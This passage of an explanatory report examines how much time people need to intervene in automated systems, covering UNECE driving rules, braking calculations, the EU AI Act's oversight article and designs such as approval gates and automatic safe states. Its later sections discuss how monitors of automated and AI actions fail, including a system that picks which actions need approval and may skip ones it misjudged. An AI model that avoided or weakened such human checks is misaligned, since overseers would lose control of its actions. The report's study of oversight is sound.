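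For a driver who is paying attention, the regulation requires the car's actions to remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time in each situation, but it does not specify that time in seconds. The car must tell the driver "with appropriate lead time" that it is approaching a limit. The manufacturer must document any limits the car cannot detect and convince the approval authority that they do not make the system unsafe. This flexibility makes sense because a driver has much less time to respond to a sudden swerve than to a gentle drift, but it makes the result depend heavily on how strictly the authority examines the evidence.

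The rules also require the system to warn the driver and avoid a sudden loss of steering support if the car starts to drift over a lane line in a bend that is too tight for it. The two cars that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested instead switched off lane keeping as the warning sounded.

### Cars that offer both levels

A car with both Level 2 and Level 3 systems gives its driver two sets of rules to remember. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025), in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, discuss mode confusion, in which a driver's idea of what the system is doing differs from what it is actually doing. (SOTIF is the safety of a system that is working as designed, and an HMI is a human-machine interface.)

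Mode confusion can undo the time allowances described above. A driver who believes that Level 3 is active may start reading and expect the car to handle hazards until it issues a takeover request. If the car is actually in Level 2, it will prompt the driver within 5 seconds to look up, but it isn't guaranteed to avoid an obstacle before then. UNECE requires the two modes to have clearly different displays. In 2025, the Dutch transport ministry was considering whether approval should also include checks on how drivers and systems interact. Such checks would be useful because displays that meet the requirement can still confuse people.

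### Remote operators of fully automated cars

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which have no driver to take over. It allows a remote intervention operator to help, for example by confirming a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, but the operator may not drive. This is remote assistance, so a late response from the operator should only delay the vehicle. Tesla's low-speed remote driving would not fit this definition.

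Since the safety case includes no human response time, regulators need another way to decide whether the vehicle is safe enough. The EU regulation sets a target accident rate per hour, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which adds that meeting such a target is difficult to prove. For instance, to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has fewer than one fatal crash in 10 million hours, a company would need about 30 million hours without a fatal crash. This difficulty is one reason regulators still use simulated drivers, despite their faults.

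### Changes in 2026

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems, which do not cover driver assistance. Countries approved the same requirements in two votes because the countries belong to two different treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the 1958 treaty accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

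Negotiators were still changing the fallback requirements of the new UN regulation, No. 185, shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Its driving standard resembles the one in Regulation 157. The car must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reports, and the manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Regulators will therefore need a good definition of a competent driver for far more situations than motorway cut-ins.

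UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a UNECE official told the news agency AFP that he expected this in January 2027. The later date is more credible for Regulation 185, because on 30 July the United Nations (2026) was still notifying treaty members of the text and their right to object.

The forum also adopted a second series of amendments to the older Regulation 171 at the same meetings, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The original text did not fully cover hands-off driving or manoeuvres that the car starts by itself, so its hands-on limits may not apply to newer systems. The Council of the EU also listed Regulation 157 among the rules that the forum might modify in June. China is drafting mandatory national standards for Levels 3 and 4, which will include stronger requirements for training and informing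 users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

### Where the time limits come from

UNECE cites no experiment for the 10-second minimum in Regulation 157, the related limits of 4, 15 and 30 seconds, or the warning times in Regulation 171. Governments negotiate and vote on these texts, so the limits rest on agreement. Experiments may have influenced the negotiators, but the regulations do not show how.

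The 10 seconds are compatible with the research. They are several times the average takeover time and close to the time budgets that some researchers recommend for distracted drivers. However, this doesn't show that the negotiators derived the figure from the research. Readers of the regulation can't tell what share of drivers the negotiators expected to respond in time, or whether 8 or 15 seconds would have been noticeably worse or better.

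The origins of the simulated drivers are easier to trace. Olleja and colleagues found no source in Regulation 157 for the fixed-delay model's values, but a 2022 document from the Japanese carmakers' association gives some of the background. The Fuzzy Safety Model comes from published research. This openness allowed independent researchers to test the models and find their faults.

Some of the evidence is available only to manufacturers and approval authorities. For example, a manufacturer whose system checks for blinking and head movements every 30 seconds has to justify that choice in documents that are not part of the regulation's text. Carmakers and authorities could improve the limits by publishing how often real Level 3 drivers respond within 10 seconds and how often the car has to stop by itself.

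## When a person can intervene before the commitment point

Whether 10 seconds is long enough for a driver depends on how much of that time the car needs for itself. Take a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 7 m/s²:

> stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 27.8² ÷ 14 ≈ 55 m
>
> lead time for braking = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 27.8 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.0 s

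Braking must start about 2 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at constant speed. That moment is the commitment point for stopping in time. A driver with a time budget of 5 seconds therefore has about 3 seconds to respond.

### How many drivers respond too late

A driver is too late if their takeover time is longer than the time budget minus the lead time. The table gives the share of late drivers, estimated from the lognormal distribution of takeover times (median 3.0 seconds) in the section on test methods. The decelerations for wet roads and snow are rough assumptions.

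| Speed and road | Lead time | Late with 5 s | Late with 7 s | Late with 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, dry (7 m/s²) | 2.0 s | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| 50 km/h, dry (7 m/s²) | 1.0 s | 25% | 5% | under 1% |
| 130 km/h, dry (7 m/s²) | 2.6 s | 71% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 km/h, wet (4 m/s²) | 3.5 s | 95% | 36% | 3% |
| 100 km/h, packed snow (2 m/s²) | 6.9 s | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, a 5-second budget leaves drivers almost exactly the median takeover time, so about half of them are late. Adding half a second to that budget would cut the share who are late from 51% to 36%, while adding it to a 10-second budget would cut the share only from 1.0% to 0.7%.

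Grip can affect the lead time more than speed does. Going from 100 to 130 km/h on a dry road adds 0.6 seconds, while a wet road adds 1.5 seconds. If a car gave its driver 7 seconds in all weather, about three times as many drivers would intervene too late in rain as in dry weather.

A driver who responds late can still avoid a serious crash. At 100 km/h on a dry road, a driver who brakes 0.1 seconds after the commitment point hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h, while one who brakes 1 second after it hits the obstacle at about 71 km/h.

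### How the assumptions affect the answer

The calculation leaves out automatic braking, which UN Regulation 157 requires of a Level 3 car. It also assumes that drivers brake fully at once and do not steer. Steering would help little at 100 km/h, because a hard lane change, at 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, takes 1.9 seconds, almost as long as the lead time for braking. But a lane change takes the same time at any speed, so at 130 km/h a driver could start to steer up to 0.7 seconds after it was too late to brake, if the next lane was free.

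The most doubtful assumption is that drivers respond equally fast whatever the budget. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues described earlier, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. If the spread of takeover times shrinks in proportion to the average, using these averages reduces the late shares in the first row from 51% to 14% and from 11% to 6%.

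With a 10-second budget, the estimated late share of 1% is probably too low, because drivers see less reason to hurry. Using the average of 3.95 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found in low-urgency conditions would raise it to 3%. A longer budget still reduces the late share, but by much less than in the first row.

The distribution also comes from young drivers who had no other task. If holding a phone lengthened every response time by 26%, as Zhang and colleagues' model estimates, the share of drivers who respond too late with a 7-second budget would rise from 11% to 26%.

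All these figures apply only when the warning comes early enough to be useful. When it comes as late as it did in the tests of Level 2 cars and in the Tempe crash, almost nobody who relies on it can act in time.

### What a person needs besides time

Besides enough time, an operator needs an informative signal, the authority to override the machine, an action they already know how to take, and a fallback that is safer than carrying on. A driver with 8 seconds to respond can still fail if the warning tone doesn't indicate what is wrong or the car doesn't respond to the brake pedal. A stop button that cuts power is not a safe fallback for a machine that falls over when unpowered.

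The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes cases in which people lacked one or more of these. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm at Poland's public employment services sorted job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but some managers discouraged or prohibited this.

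An automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots had controls but little information about the system and inadequate training, and they struggled to override it. This contributed to two fatal crashes.

EDPS uses Sterz and colleagues' (2024) four conditions for effective oversight. Operators need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the system's decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit their role. The braking calculation has no equivalent of the last condition because it is safe to assume that drivers want to avoid the obstacle. Someone who checks decisions about other people may have different priorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, managers set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without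 reviewing them properly.

EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, but time is not one of the four conditions. Signal-Time-Authority, a 2026 proposal by an independent researcher, includes it. Under this proposal, monitoring can control an action only if a usable signal, enough time, effective authority and a valid policy are all present before a "commitment event", such as sending an email, deleting data or moving a machine beyond the point where it can stop safely. A monitor that lacks any of these requirements may still produce a useful record, but it cannot prevent harm from that action.

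The only evidence for the proposal comes from simulations with synthetic data. Unsafe actions went ahead when the monitor could only observe, and control got worse when the researcher removed the signal, time, authority or policy. Abrupt shutdowns prevented some unsafe actions but did more harm of their own. The simulations use the framework's own simplified assumptions, so they can test whether it is consistent but not whether it describes real operators, as the researcher acknowledges. The framework is still a useful checklist. For example, an engineer who finds that operators have no authority to stop a machine will know not to spend money on an earlier warning.

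### Oversight and control

People use the word "oversight" both for preventing a failure and for examining it afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate the two. They define control as the human or technical measures that prevent failures before or during operation. Oversight detects failures, corrects them or encourages people to prevent the next one. It takes place after the event or at the level of policy, and can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control.

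By Manheim and Homewood's definition, a Level 2 driver who brakes for a lorry exercises control, while an official who studies crash reports exercises oversight. EDPS defines human oversight as monitoring a system with the ability to intervene, and focuses on intervening before the system's output takes effect. Manheim and Homewood would count much of that as control.

Whether a person oversees a system or is part of its control can depend on what counts as the system. For example, an inspector who rejects faulty products from an automated production line oversees the line from outside if the line is treated as a complete system, but is part of the control if the system is the whole factory.

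Whether the inspector can intervene in time depends on which harm the inspector is supposed to prevent, so there is no need to decide where the system ends. The inspector acts after the commitment point for wasting the material but before the commitment point for a customer receiving a faulty product, and can therefore prevent only the second harm.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments from 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to:

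- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

Article 14 covers the signal, the authority, the action and the fallback, but sets no response time. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closest, saying that systems should, where appropriate, help the person decide "if, when and how" to intervene. It also calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, which would work even if nobody responded. A manufacturer could therefore provide a working stop button that nobody has time to press, and an inspector would have no time limit in Article 14 to test it against.

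The Act sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for police, migration, border control and asylum work if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers who had watched videos of objects the car would miss still crashed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias.

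Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to automated cars or industrial robots. Under *Article 2*, only a few other articles apply to high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section B of the Act's first annex, which include the EU's approval rules for cars. According to Eurogip, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, the EU moved machinery to Section B in 2026 so that manufacturers would not need a separate assessment under the Act.

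Robot makers will probably face similar duties anyway. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add the Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery regulation, and these additions should apply by 2 August 2028. For stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

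A European standard in preparation may deal with the timing of human intervention. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a draft in August, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The second heading suggests that the drafters expect some systems to be too fast for anyone to stop. The draft also distinguishes between continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review. DIN set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments, so the final text may differ.

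Inspectors will also need a way to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training. An experiment can show whether those staff find errors and override them correctly, but it takes expertise and money, and the company may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff.

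Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an experiment, for example by running the experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That would be too lenient for systems that can injure someone within seconds, because the trained Volvo drivers who crashed would have passed a checklist.

### Four ways to design for a slow human response

Designers can warn people earlier, run the machine more slowly, make it wait for approval, or have it enter a safe state automatically and let people review the event later.

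Earlier warnings and lower speeds are easiest to compare. Suppose a car on a dry road warns its driver as soon as its sensors detect a stationary obstacle. The table uses the same distribution as before to show the effect of speed and of detecting the obstacle 50 metres further away.

| Speed | Time to respond, detected at 200 m | Late drivers | Time to respond, detected at 250 m | Late drivers |
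|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 7.4 s | 2% | 9.7 s | under 1% |
| 100 km/h | 5.2 s | 10% | 7.0 s | 2% |
| 130 km/h | 3.0 s | 53% | 4.3 s | 20% |

Slowing from 130 to 100 km/h helps more than the extra 50 metres, because the car takes longer to reach the obstacle and needs less time to brake. The sensors would have to detect the obstacle about 280 metres away to reduce the share of late interventions to 10% at 130 km/h.

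An earlier warning is no use if the machine does not detect the hazard. A lower speed still helps, because a person who notices the hazard unaided has more time to intervene. However, it makes every journey longer, even when nothing goes wrong. People may also offset the benefit through their own behaviour, like the students who stood much closer to a slow robot arm than to a fast one.

A machine can postpone the commitment point by waiting for a person's approval. This works for a robotaxi that has stopped to request guidance about a bag in the road, but a car moving at 100 km/h travels 28 metres for every second it waits. Software can often wait, for example by holding an email until someone approves it.

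People may then approve things without thinking. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

Approval also takes a lot of labour. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request can handle 960 in an eight-hour day without a break. A system that takes 10,000 actions a day would need more than ten such reviewers, so its designers would have to choose which actions need approval. If the system selects them instead, it may not request approval for an action it has misjudged.

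With automatic safe action, the machine responds at once and people study the event afterwards. A light curtain that stops a robot works this way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too quickly for human oversight, so engineers program their limits in advance. Without any human supervision, designers must specify every relevant situation, which is much harder for a car in a city than for a pump.

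How much a later review can achieve depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A bank that discovers a fraud soon enough can reverse the transaction. The police can release someone they arrested because of a system's mistake, but EDPS points out that the harm has already begun by then. After an injury, a review can only help prevent future injuries.

For hazards that develop within a few seconds, automatic safe action is the best of the four designs because it is the only one that does not need a quick human response. Approval is better for actions that can wait but are hard to undo, such as deleting records. Lower speeds and earlier warnings are useful additions in both cases, though neither protects anyone if the person does not respond. Researchers do not seem to have tested all four designs on the same task, so this ranking is based on the calculations and cases above.

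### Keeping an override without relying on it

The best reason to keep a human override is that automatic protection works only against hazards the machine recognises. A person may notice hazards the machine misses, as did the driver who braked when a train vanished from the car's display.

An operator who is far from reliable can still greatly reduce failures. Suppose the automation misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the driver then fails to avoid it 28% of the time, as happened on Volvo's test track. Together they would fail to avoid about 0.28 obstacles in 1,000, less than a third as many as the automation alone.

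The benefit disappears if designers use the operator as a reason to build less reliable automation. If the automation missed four obstacles in 1,000 instead of one, the car and driver together would fail 1.12 times in 1,000, which is worse than the better automation with nobody watching. Uber relied on the operator in this way when it disabled Volvo's emergency braking.

The EDPS warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes suggested unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. The suppliers assumed that doctors would notice, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

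People also override machines that are working correctly. If the driver in the example caused a collision in one of every 1,000 encounters that the car would have handled safely, the override would add about one collision per 1,000 encounters and prevent only 0.72. Regulation 157 accounts for this risk by letting a Level 3 car block a driver's swerve into an occupied lane.

Designers should therefore keep the override but make the machine acceptably safe without it wherever they can. They should rely on the operator only as far as is justified by tests in which ordinary users are taken by surprise. Manheim and Homewood argue that a developer has to show why its supervision is sufficient for a particular risk, and that pointing to a "human in the loop" is not enough. A Level 2 car cannot be safe without its driver, so evidence about drivers matters more for this design than for any other.

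### Why driving times do not apply to software decisions

A person who reviews a loan decision or a command from a software agent may also have limited time, but the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not indicate how much they need. The driver responds to a familiar kind of danger with one of a few possible actions, while a reviewer has to understand the system's decision and judge whether it is right. The time this takes depends on the question. In an example from EDPS, checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

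Drivers can also see an obstacle getting closer, whereas a wrong credit score looks just like a correct one, even right before the bank acts on it. Some problems, such as discrimination, may become visible only when someone compares many decisions. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions and that a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether an error occurred, and a researcher would have no clear event to start timing from.

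The commitment point also works differently in software. A car's speed and brakes determine the last moment for stopping, and nobody can postpone it once the car is close to the obstacle. In software, the commitment point may come milliseconds after the decision, but an engineer may be able to delay it, for example by holding every payment for an hour. With an hour available, there is little reason to measure whether reviewers can respond in 3 seconds or 5.

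A fast response can even be a bad sign. A driver who brakes after one second has probably helped, but a reviewer who approves a long document after one second has almost certainly not read it. The time to that click, like the time until a driver's hand reaches the wheel, measures only a movement, not whether the person has understood the situation.

The methods used to test drivers are more useful here than the results. Researchers could plant errors in a reviewer's ordinary work at unexpected moments and record whether the reviewer blocks each one before it takes effect. They would have to count the errors that nobody finds, recruit as many participants as a controllability test with the same target, and repeat the test for each kind of work. Langer and colleagues point out that supervising a vehicle may require long periods of vigilance, while reviewing hiring decisions may require training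 in moral reasoning.
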